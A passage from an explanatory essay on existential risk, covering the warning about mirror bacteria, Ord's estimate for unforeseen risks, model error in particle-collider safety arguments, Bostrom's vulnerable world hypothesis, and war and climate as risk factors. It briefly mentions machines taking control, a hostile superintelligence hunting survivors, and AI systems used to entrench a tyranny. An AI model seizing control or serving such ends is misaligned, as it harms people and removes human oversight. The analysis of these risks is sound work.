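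Mirror bacteria would also have fewer enemies outside the body. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the small creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, since much of the available food would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness. Sebastian Oehm, one of the scientists behind the warning, told Zadeh (2026), in *The Doomsday Organism*, that the bacteria would grow slowly but still multiply, because they would die even more slowly. Even a population that doubled only once a month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

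Doctors might protect some people with new antibiotics, but nobody could treat every forest and wild animal. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They give no probability for this and don't predict extinction. But the usual reasons for expecting survivors are weaker here than in an ordinary pandemic. Crops might fail while people were falling ill, and it might never be safe for people in sealed shelters to come out.

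### How the researchers changed their minds

In 1992 a team reported making the first mirror-image protein. In a short response, the first warning about mirror life, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by ordinary life. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), biologists did not take the threat seriously at the time because a whole mirror organism seemed so remote.

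In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. They hoped to learn how cells work and to make drugs that the body would not quickly break down. John Glass, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. The foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

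In the same year, the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks, including this one. By February 2022 he was worried enough to describe the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping he would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the specialists he consulted could find one. From late 2023 a larger group set out to disprove that mirror cells would be an existential threat. The immunologist Timothy Hand was not concerned at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps of the immune response, in which immune cells have to detect and capture an invader using molecules that are left- or right-handed.

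Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 grant, and Glass came to think that their own field might lead to a catastrophe. They were among the 38 scientists who published the warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Most of the 38 had begun as sceptics, and some were arguing against work they had wanted to do, which makes the warning more credible. But a foundation already concerned with catastrophic risk had paid for some of the early research, and people who discuss a frightening idea in private for a long time may influence one another.

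Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones designed to survive only in a laboratory, unless compelling new evidence shows that they would be safe. Built-in safeguards can fail, and someone else could remove them. Adamala's group also wants funders to reject work aimed at creating mirror organisms, and governments to consider controls on the last steps towards creating them, including monitoring who buys certain materials. The group would not restrict most research on individual mirror molecules, because these can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines. Scientists could also study how the immune system responds to such molecules without building a mirror bacterium.

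### The response in 2025 and 2026

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that year that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international limits should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

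In July 2026 the White House approved a policy that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The text from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office, has a footnote that extends the ban to creating mirror organisms (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, but it doesn't outlaw all privately funded work, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), goes further and recommends that the United States commit itself never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so.

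Some scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that harm to humanity from mirror life was "about position 382 on my list". He expects mirror bacteria to do badly among well-adapted competitors and food they can't use. Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of ordinary germs already come in both forms, and the immune system recognises both. According to a National Academies document, the body might make antibodies against mirror proteins on living mirror cells, but nobody has done the experiments.

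Ellington's objection matters because the worst scenario requires the bacteria to multiply in the wild, and nobody has measured how fast they would grow or die there. Experiments with mirror molecules could show whether the immune system would respond, but they would reveal much less about how the bacteria would fare in soil and oceans. The decisive test would be to make the organism, which the warning is meant to prevent. Esvelt thinks no critic has yet made a serious case that mirror life would be safe, but even if he is right, that doesn't show the worst outcome is likely.

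The most practically important disagreement is over where mirror-life research should stop. Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, has spent a decade working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. He says a mirror ribosome could speed up the search for new drugs and that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Adamala would stop before the ribosome because she thinks that making a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward after that. Most estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, but Glass told Zadeh that a mirror ribosome would change that. Work on ordinary cells is also moving quickly. In July 2026 Quanta Magazine described a cell built from scratch that grows and divides but still depends on deliveries of food and ribosomes.

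### How much warning there was

The physicists of 1942 identified the risk of atmospheric ignition during a secret wartime programme. They had about three years before the test, believed that Germany might get the bomb first, and could not ask outsiders to check their work. Stopping would have meant giving up a weapon that their government badly wanted. The biologists warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone could make one, published their reasoning, and asked other scientists to challenge it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that mirror bacteria should be much easier to give up than nuclear weapons, because they seem to offer few benefits, while nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage.

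The physicists had less time, but they could estimate the danger from a few well-understood processes. Biologists cannot calculate what a new organism would do to every ecosystem on Earth, so their extra time will be most useful if it leads to rules that stay in force even while experts disagree about the risk.

### Are new risks running out?

In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord suggested plotting when people discovered each major risk, to see whether discoveries were slowing down. He was talking about natural hazards, and said he didn't think there were "particular signs" of running out. The table is a rough attempt at this that also includes human-made dangers.

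| Year | Danger | How people came to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Ignition of the atmosphere | Teller raises it while planning the atomic bomb |
| 1951 | Machines taking control | The mathematician Alan Turing predicts it in a lecture |
| 1955 | Extinction through nuclear war | Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others issue a manifesto |
| 1960 | Asteroid impacts | Scientists confirm that asteroids make craters |
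| 1974 | Engineered germs | Biologists call for a pause in some genetic experiments |
| 1983 | Nuclear winter | Sagan and other scientists propose it |
| 1986 | Self-copying nanomachines | The engineer Eric Drexler describes them in a book |
| 2024 | Mirror bacteria | Adamala and colleagues publish their warning |

Five of the eight dates fall between 1940 and 1982, and three between 1983 and 2025. With so few entries, that difference could easily be chance, so the table fits Ord's remark but gives it little support. The table also depends on hindsight. It includes atmospheric ignition because that alarm became famous, and it leaves out many that were forgotten.

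The count also depends on how broadly one defines a danger. One could include nuclear winter under nuclear war, and mirror bacteria under the genetic engineering disasters on Leslie's 1996 list. But that list gave readers no reason to study molecules with reversed handedness, or to expect a germ that threatened both crops and people.

The last date is the most doubtful. If mirror life is dated to 1992, when the Purdue chemists mentioned it, the table lists no new risks in the more than 30 years since, and discoveries appear to have slowed sharply. But no one investigated that early warning thoroughly for about three decades. Other dangers first noticed in the 2000s or 2010s may not have been thoroughly investigated yet either, so any such table probably undercounts recent discoveries.

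## Why unknown risks are given a probability

Anyone who lists the dangers to humanity has to decide how to treat those nobody has found yet. In 2002 Bostrom gave them an entry, "Something unforeseen", but no probability. Ord gave unforeseen anthropogenic risks a probability of 1 in 30 over a century.

### What belongs in the entry

Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk from unknown natural dangers is low, and Ord's total for natural risks already includes them. There is no such evidence for a danger that people first create in 2060, for example. The 1 in 30 estimate covers only unknown human-made dangers.

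Bostrom also kept his entry separate from hazards that people had thought of and dismissed, such as solar flares and a gradual loss of human fertility. Ord similarly separates unforeseen risks from "other anthropogenic risks", which he puts at 1 in 50. The latter category contains five named dangers: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, hostile aliens and radical scientific experiments. Together the two categories come to about 5%, half his figure for AI.

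### The dangers Ord calls "other"

If the five dangers shared the 1 in 50 equally, each would have a probability of 1 in 250, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. If the shares were unequal, at least one danger would have a higher probability. Dystopia and nanotechnology are the most likely candidates. Nobody has found life beyond the Earth, and physicists put the danger from their experiments far below 1 in 250.

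*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a dystopia might become permanent. Dictators now depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with a robot army and AI officials would need far fewer human supporters. Human loyalties also shift over generations, but a regime could preserve its values by copying its AI systems unchanged. This explains why such a tyranny might last when earlier ones fell, but not how likely anyone is to gain that much control.

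These writers worry about atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that would build things by guiding individual molecules into place. Living cells already make proteins in roughly this way, so some forms of it are clearly possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could produce medicines and computer chips, but also artificial viruses or mirror bacteria. In 2002 Bostrom considered accidents a smaller worry than misuse, because engineers could make the machines depend on a rare chemical or stop working after any mutation. He added that military competition might lead governments to accept more dangerous designs.

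Radical experiments are the best documented of the five, because physicists have published safety studies of them. Those studies also raise a problem that affects all very small risk estimates.

### Particle accelerators and the chance of a mistake

Particle accelerators smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, caused particular alarm. Some people feared that a collision might start a vacuum collapse or create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others worried about "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more strangelets until they had converted the whole planet.

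The usual answer is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar and often more violent collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But the debris from a cosmic ray keeps moving fast and might pass through the Moon without reacting, while two beams that meet head-on can leave slow debris. In 1999 the physicist Arnon Dar and his colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside new stars, with effects that astronomers should notice. The physicists concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

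Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, whose journal version appeared in 2010, ask how far anyone should trust such a number. A safety calculation gives the probability of disaster if the calculation is right. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then, reading the vertical bar as "given that",

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

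The safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

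The chance that experts' work contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Some mistakes are slips in calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In other cases the model leaves out something that matters, as it did at Castle Bravo, or the theory itself is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, which is too low by a factor of more than a hundred, because the physics he relied on did not include radioactivity.

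An error could also mean that the danger is smaller than the report claims. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go any lower, so an error big enough to matter can only raise it. Estimates of large risks can be wrong in either direction. If an argument for a 10% risk from AI is flawed, the right figure might just as well be 1% as 30%.

Dar's argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was safe, for example, takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the observation selection effect. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

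Another group of physicists, led by Wit Busza, reviewed RHIC. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), they put the risk below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised their analysis, they changed the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what level of risk was acceptable.

Both corrections ended with a lower limit on the risk. Two cases don't prove much, but they show that an argument for safety can be flawed and still reach a true conclusion. P(X | not A) is therefore the most important number in the formula and the hardest to estimate.

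For the LHC, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano reduced the chance of a decisive flaw by giving three arguments about black holes, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped some made by cosmic rays, without coming to harm. If that argument failed too, black holes either would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

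In a talk, Mangano put the probability of a collider disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) compares this with the error rates found in other scientific work, which suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong. If it is wrong, the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure is meaningless, though the collider may still be safe.

Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the LHC would have to be if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths. Since the Earth's destruction would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula, which is the chance of a flaw in the safety argument times the chance of disaster given a flaw, would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low. Physicists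 could reply that many possible flaws would leave the basic evidence from cosmic rays intact. That is a reason to put the chance well below 0.15%, but the argument needs to be spelled out.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, but not dropping it is just as likely to, because there is no plausible mechanism either way. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and reports should be taken at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk still rises to about one in ten million.

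Model error explains why a danger that experts have dismissed, or never considered, shouldn't get a probability of zero. But it would take about 34,000 experiments, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach Ord's figure of 1 in 30. Justifying a figure that high requires evidence that some future inventions will be much more dangerous than accelerators.

### What past discoveries suggest

Seven of the eight dangers dated earlier, from atmospheric ignition in 1942 to mirror bacteria in 2024, were human-made. At that rate, about one every 12 years, eight or nine more would appear in a century. Most of the seven add little to Ord's total, which comes mainly from AI and engineered pandemics. But if one new danger this century were as serious as engineered pandemics, it would account for the entire entry for unforeseen risks.

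This argument relies on Ord's estimates, so it will do little to persuade someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about engineered pandemics. It also leaves out the time a danger takes to develop. Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, and 75 years later they haven't. A danger first noticed in 2090 might not become serious until after Ord's hundred years are over.

Sometimes the delay is much shorter. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Another physicist, Leo Szilard, read a report of the speech, was irritated by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. The first atomic bomb exploded less than twelve years later. Wiblin and colleagues note that even Enrico Fermi was still calling a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939. Within four years he was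 in charge of the first reactor.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom begins a thought experiment with Szilard's walk in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Making an atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries. Eventually, some people who wanted to destroy a city would have done it, and Bostrom thinks civilization might not have survived.

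Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and countries have no dependable way of solving shared problems. People also have many different motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls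 the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He describes four ways in which a technology could expose such a world to disaster.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful governments have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first escapes retaliation |
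| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little harm | "Worse global warming": the climate warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the Earth |

The examples make it easier to see how an ordinary-looking discovery could be disastrous, but they don't give a probability. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also has no time limit, so the black ball might be centuries away.

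His definition of devastation is also much weaker than existential catastrophe. It requires only that 15% of the world's people die, or that the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade, and humanity would probably recover from many such disasters. The low threshold weakens his claim about luck. If an invention had killed 15% of humanity, the survivors would have been there to record it, so the absence of any such event is real evidence that black balls have been rare so far. It is weaker evidence about the future, because inventions have become more powerful.

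In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković criticizes Bostrom's urn analogy, after other critics had already attacked his proposed remedies. Ćirković objects that drawing balls is a random process and technological development isn't, because each invention builds on earlier ones through a long series of tests and improvements. He argues that researchers could therefore map the technologies that known physics allows, find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to a driver who sees thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together.

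Bostrom accepts some of this. He suggests imagining that the balls' textures give clues to their colour, and that elastic bands join some of the balls, so that pulling one out brings others with it. The early warning about mirror life supports Ćirković, while the overlooked reaction at Castle Bravo supports Bostrom. A map would make some dangers foreseeable, but it would leave out those its makers didn't know about.

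### How 1 in 30 could arise

The formula for model error also works for a whole list of risks. Let A now mean that the list is complete. If it is, the risk from unlisted causes is zero, and only the second term remains: the chance that the list is missing a serious danger, multiplied by the chance that this danger causes an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 3 chance that a serious new danger appears this century, and a 1 in 10 chance that people then fail to contain it:

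1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30

This is only an illustration and not Ord's own calculation. Other values are just as easy to defend.

| Chance of a serious new danger | If 1 in 100 lead to existential catastrophe | If 1 in 10 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| Nearly certain | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10 |

Past discoveries give some support to the higher values in the first column. There is much less evidence about how often people would fail to contain a new danger. None of the dangers found since 1942 has caused an existential catastrophe, but the most serious ones on Ord's list are still developing.

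### A century of discovery in ten years

The first factor may rise if AI speeds up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the AI workforce grows about 25-fold. Each year, efficiency improvements let the same computers run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Once the AI workforce matched all human researchers, another year of this growth would make it about 25 times as large.

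The argument depends on these trends, which they measured in early 2025, continuing until AI can do all of a researcher's job. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up less. AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit the first half of that prediction.

To show what such a decade might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Physicists would have less than four months, instead of three years, to think about whether a nuclear explosion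 could ignite the atmosphere.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say their list of coming challenges is incomplete, and that most future technologies might be ones nobody has imagined yet. They think many of the last century's major developments were far from foreseeable in 1925, even for someone trying hard to predict them. Faster research would also bring protective inventions sooner, and richer societies tend to spend more on safety. But people and institutions would speed up much less than research, and a protective device doesn't help until somebody has built and distributed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years.

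Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is hard to separate from his estimate for AI. If an AI system invents a new kind of weapon and a government uses it, the disaster could go in either category. The sensible rule is to classify it by what people would have had to control to prevent it, which in this case is the weapon and the government. Double counting would not change Ord's total very much. If the risks are independent, his estimates combine to about 18%, and removing the unforeseen category would lower that to about 15%.

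### Whether the number means anything

A more basic complaint is that Ord made the number up. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises a similar habit, though it doesn't discuss the 1 in 30. Someone gives a surprising claim a probability of, say, 1% without substantial new evidence, then relies on the enormous stakes to make it matter. The post calls for extensive argument before anyone assigns a probability like that to a claim that initially looked implausible.

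It is plausible that somebody will create a serious new danger this century, since people did so several times in the last one. The other half of the estimate, that such a danger will destroy humanity's potential, is a much stronger claim with less support. Ord offers the figure only as a personal judgement, but even his margin of a factor of three either way looks too narrow here. The estimates in the table above range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 using only reasonable numbers.

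Events are unlikely to refute the estimate either. If it is right, there is a 97% chance of a century with no such catastrophe, so a safe century would hardly count against it. People can test parts of it, though. If scientists searched seriously for new dangers over the next thirty years, finding none would be a good reason to lower the first factor, and finding several but dealing with each one early would be a reason to lower the second.

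The probability given to unknown risks can also affect decisions. Suppose that a programme of general preparation would halve the danger from half of all unforeseen risks and do nothing about the rest. It would cut a total unforeseen risk of 1 in 30 to 1 in 40, a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points. Abolishing nuclear war would remove only 0.1 points by Ord's estimates. If the unforeseen risk were instead 1 in 3,000, the same programme would achieve about a twelfth as much as abolishing nuclear war. Someone choosing between the two therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the unforeseen risk.

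### Preparing without knowing the cause

Prevention is the hardest of the three layers of defence to apply to an unknown danger, but people can strengthen the other two, response and resilience, without knowing what is coming. They can also try to discover unknown dangers through horizon scanning, a systematic search for new risks, which Ord recommends. Ćirković's map of possible technologies would be an ambitious form of it. People also have to follow up on the risks they find, which took decades in the case of mirror life.

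Stored food would help after any disaster that ruined harvests, whether the cause was dust, smoke or a new crop disease, but people would have to store it in advance. If they started too late, Ord would date the catastrophe to the last moment when they could still have stored enough food or started developing substitutes.

Refuges protect against any disaster that people can wait out. No single place is safe from every known disaster, let alone the unknown ones, so a varied set of refuges, such as some underground, some on remote islands and some at sea, would be better than one very strong shelter. The survivors would also need tools, seeds and knowledge to rebuild. Food and shelter would not help against strangelets, a vacuum collapse or a hostile superintelligence that searched for survivors, and would do little to end a dystopia.

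Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the danger of a new technology while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two then criticise each other's work. Independent teams should also repeat the calculations, which would have been a cheap precaution for RHIC. Bostrom considers caution a weak defence in general, because one careless developer can undo the care of all the others. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might still have tested the bomb, for fear that Germany would get one first.

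He puts more hope in changing the order of inventions, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. For example, researchers could avoid work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium and speed up work on detecting disease outbreaks. This requires some idea of which research is dangerous, so it works better for suspected risks than for complete surprises.

Trying to reduce the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe would not achieve much by itself. Bostrom estimates that halving that number might cut the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or a million to devastate civilization, so halving their number is unlikely to bring it below the number needed.

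Bostrom thinks only two measures could protect the world against black balls in general. One is effective global governance, and the other is policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack. As an extreme example of the second, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyzes the recordings. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. He acknowledges very serious drawbacks, which he leaves for others to weigh, and doesn't claim that the system would be worth adopting overall.

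Besides the risk of a permanent dystopia, Ćirković warns that oppression could create more of the people the surveillance is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Ćirković doesn't measure how many of them totalitarian rule has produced. If he is right, resisting totalitarianism would reduce the danger from new weapons as well as the danger of dystopia, even if nobody knew in advance what the weapons were.

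## How climate change and great-power war raise other risks

Ord thinks wars between great powers, and the threat of them, account for about a tenth of all existential risk this century. His table has no row for these wars, and most of the risk they pose is counted in other rows, because a government that expects a war is more likely to build new weapons or rush the development of AI. The table puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, but Ord thinks climate change may add more risk by making other dangers worse.

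### Risks and risk factors

Ord distinguishes existential risks, such as asteroids, from risk factors, which raise the chance that something else will destroy humanity's potential. Health researchers treat smoking in a similar way when they ask how many deaths from cancer, heart disease and everything else would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the same question works for existential risk:

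contribution of a factor = total risk with it − total risk without it

Ord guesses that existential risk would be about a tenth lower in a world certain to have no great-power war. A tenth of his 1 in 6 estimate for total risk is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is more than 160 times his total for natural risks. He has noticed that people who worry about existential risk admire anyone who works on asteroids but don't regard a diplomat who eases tension between the United States and China as one of their own, even though the diplomat is working on a far larger problem by Ord's estimates.

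The contributions of different factors can overlap, so they don't have to add up to the total. Suppose 2 points of risk arise only when governments are both preparing for war and struggling with climate disasters. Removing either factor would remove those 2 points, so each contributes 2, but removing both would still remove only 2.

Ord calls the idea of risk factors dangerous because nearly everything people already value, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little, so anyone could relabel a favourite cause as work on human survival. Comparing the risk with and without a factor would expose weak cases, but nobody can observe the world without it, so the 1 in 60 figure is a guess based on another guess.

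### How great-power war adds risk

There have been about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*. At that rate, 2% a year, the chance of at least one in the next 80 years would be about 80% (1 − 0.98⁸⁰), and the chance of going 80 years without one, as the world has since 1945, would be only 20%. The peace since 1945 is some evidence that such wars have become rarer, but it could also be luck. *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%.

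Nuclear war accounts for only 0.1 points of Ord's total, so nearly all of his 1.7 points must come from other risks. The cold war shows how great-power rivalry could raise risks without direct fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union expanded their arsenals from about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 to tens of thousands in the 1980s. Rivalry also kept the Soviet biological weapons programme going, whose accidental releases killed dozens of people and could have started a pandemic in peacetime.

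Tension also makes it harder for governments to work together. In 2022 the Russian delegation reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, after the invasion of Ukraine damaged relations with the West. That year China also left climate talks with the United States in a dispute over Taiwan.

The effect on AI could matter most, because AI is the largest risk in the table. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to cut short safety work on its own systems. If great-power rivalry raised the risk from AI from 9% to 10%, that increase alone would account for more than half of Ord's 1.7 points. But companies would still race each other in a peaceful world, so rivalry between states causes only part of the rush. Frightened governments may also fund vaccines, shelters and disease monitoring that they would otherwise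 neglect. Ord's figure is plausible, but it depends on the balance of these effects, which nobody has measured.

### AI in nuclear warning and decisions

80,000 Hours expects pressure to build AI into nuclear command and control, because AI could process data and support decisions faster than people can. In their 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins include military escalation among the ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe.

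AI might make warning systems safer. Software that compared data from every radar and satellite at once might have dismissed the false alarm of 1979 in seconds. But AI can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it trained on, such as a nuclear attack. No one has recordings of a real one, so developers would have to rely on exercises and simulations. In 1983, an AI system might have classified the warning that Petrov doubted as real unless its training had prepared it for such errors.

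In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the agreement, AI could still interpret warnings of an attack and recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide may simply accept the recommendation. AI raises the overall risk if it leads people to trust more false alarms than it prevents. If AI doubled the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, which Ord puts at 5%, his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

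### The direct risk from climate change

When Ord began researching climate change, he hoped to rule out the most extreme possibilities quickly. One is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth ends up like Venus. He found a good paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause this unless the sun were brighter or closer. A "moist greenhouse", with about 40°C of warming, is also unlikely, but it might be possible according to some models.

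He then considered two stores of carbon, the permafrost and the methane clathrates, which are ice-like deposits under the sea. Both hold far more carbon than people have emitted. Scientists expect any release to be partial and very slow, but they can't put a firm limit on it. The clathrates hold roughly 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about as much as all known fossil fuel reserves. Researchers estimate that burning those reserves would warm the world by 9 to 13°C.

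Even extreme warming would probably leave places to live. Ord looked at models of up to 20°C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas, since coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would stay cooler. Most people might die, but he sees no reason why a smaller habitable world couldn't support a civilization. Wiblin objected that a billion people might be too few to run modern industry. Ord replied that humanity already had a fairly advanced economy when it numbered a billion, and that survivors would also know how later technologies worked.

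Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore mostly covers mechanisms nobody has found. He compares this with fearing nuclear war before anyone had thought of nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Thorstad considers the figure too high. The case for a lower figure is strong, because Ord looked for a fatal mechanism and didn't find one. A general suspicion of unprecedented change could support 1 in 100,000 as easily as 1 in 1,000.

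### Changes in the climate evidence

In his 2024 update, Ord gave two reasons to think the existential risk from climate change had fallen. The first was that emissions were clearly not following RCP 8.5, the worst of the standard scenarios climate scientists use for the century and the source of many of the most alarming predictions. Ord wrote that the world was heading somewhere between the two lowest of the original four scenarios. Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* (2022) likewise put the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C.

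The second reason was a narrower estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks, this warming would be about 1.2°C. For 40 years scientists had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C and now thinks there is a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. Ord points out that people brought about the first change by reducing their emissions, whereas the second was only a discovery that the climate was less likely to be extremely sensitive.

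Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, were less reassured by the same IPCC report. They put an 18% chance on a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C, which is hard to reconcile with the report's new range of 2.5 to 4°C. If a third of the probability lies outside that range and half of that is on the high side, only about 17% lies above 4°C, and less above 4.5°C. Their figure is closer to the 1 in 6 that Ord had used under the old range. They also say that total emissions until then had matched RCP 8.5 most closely, though they accept that cheap renewable energy may change this.

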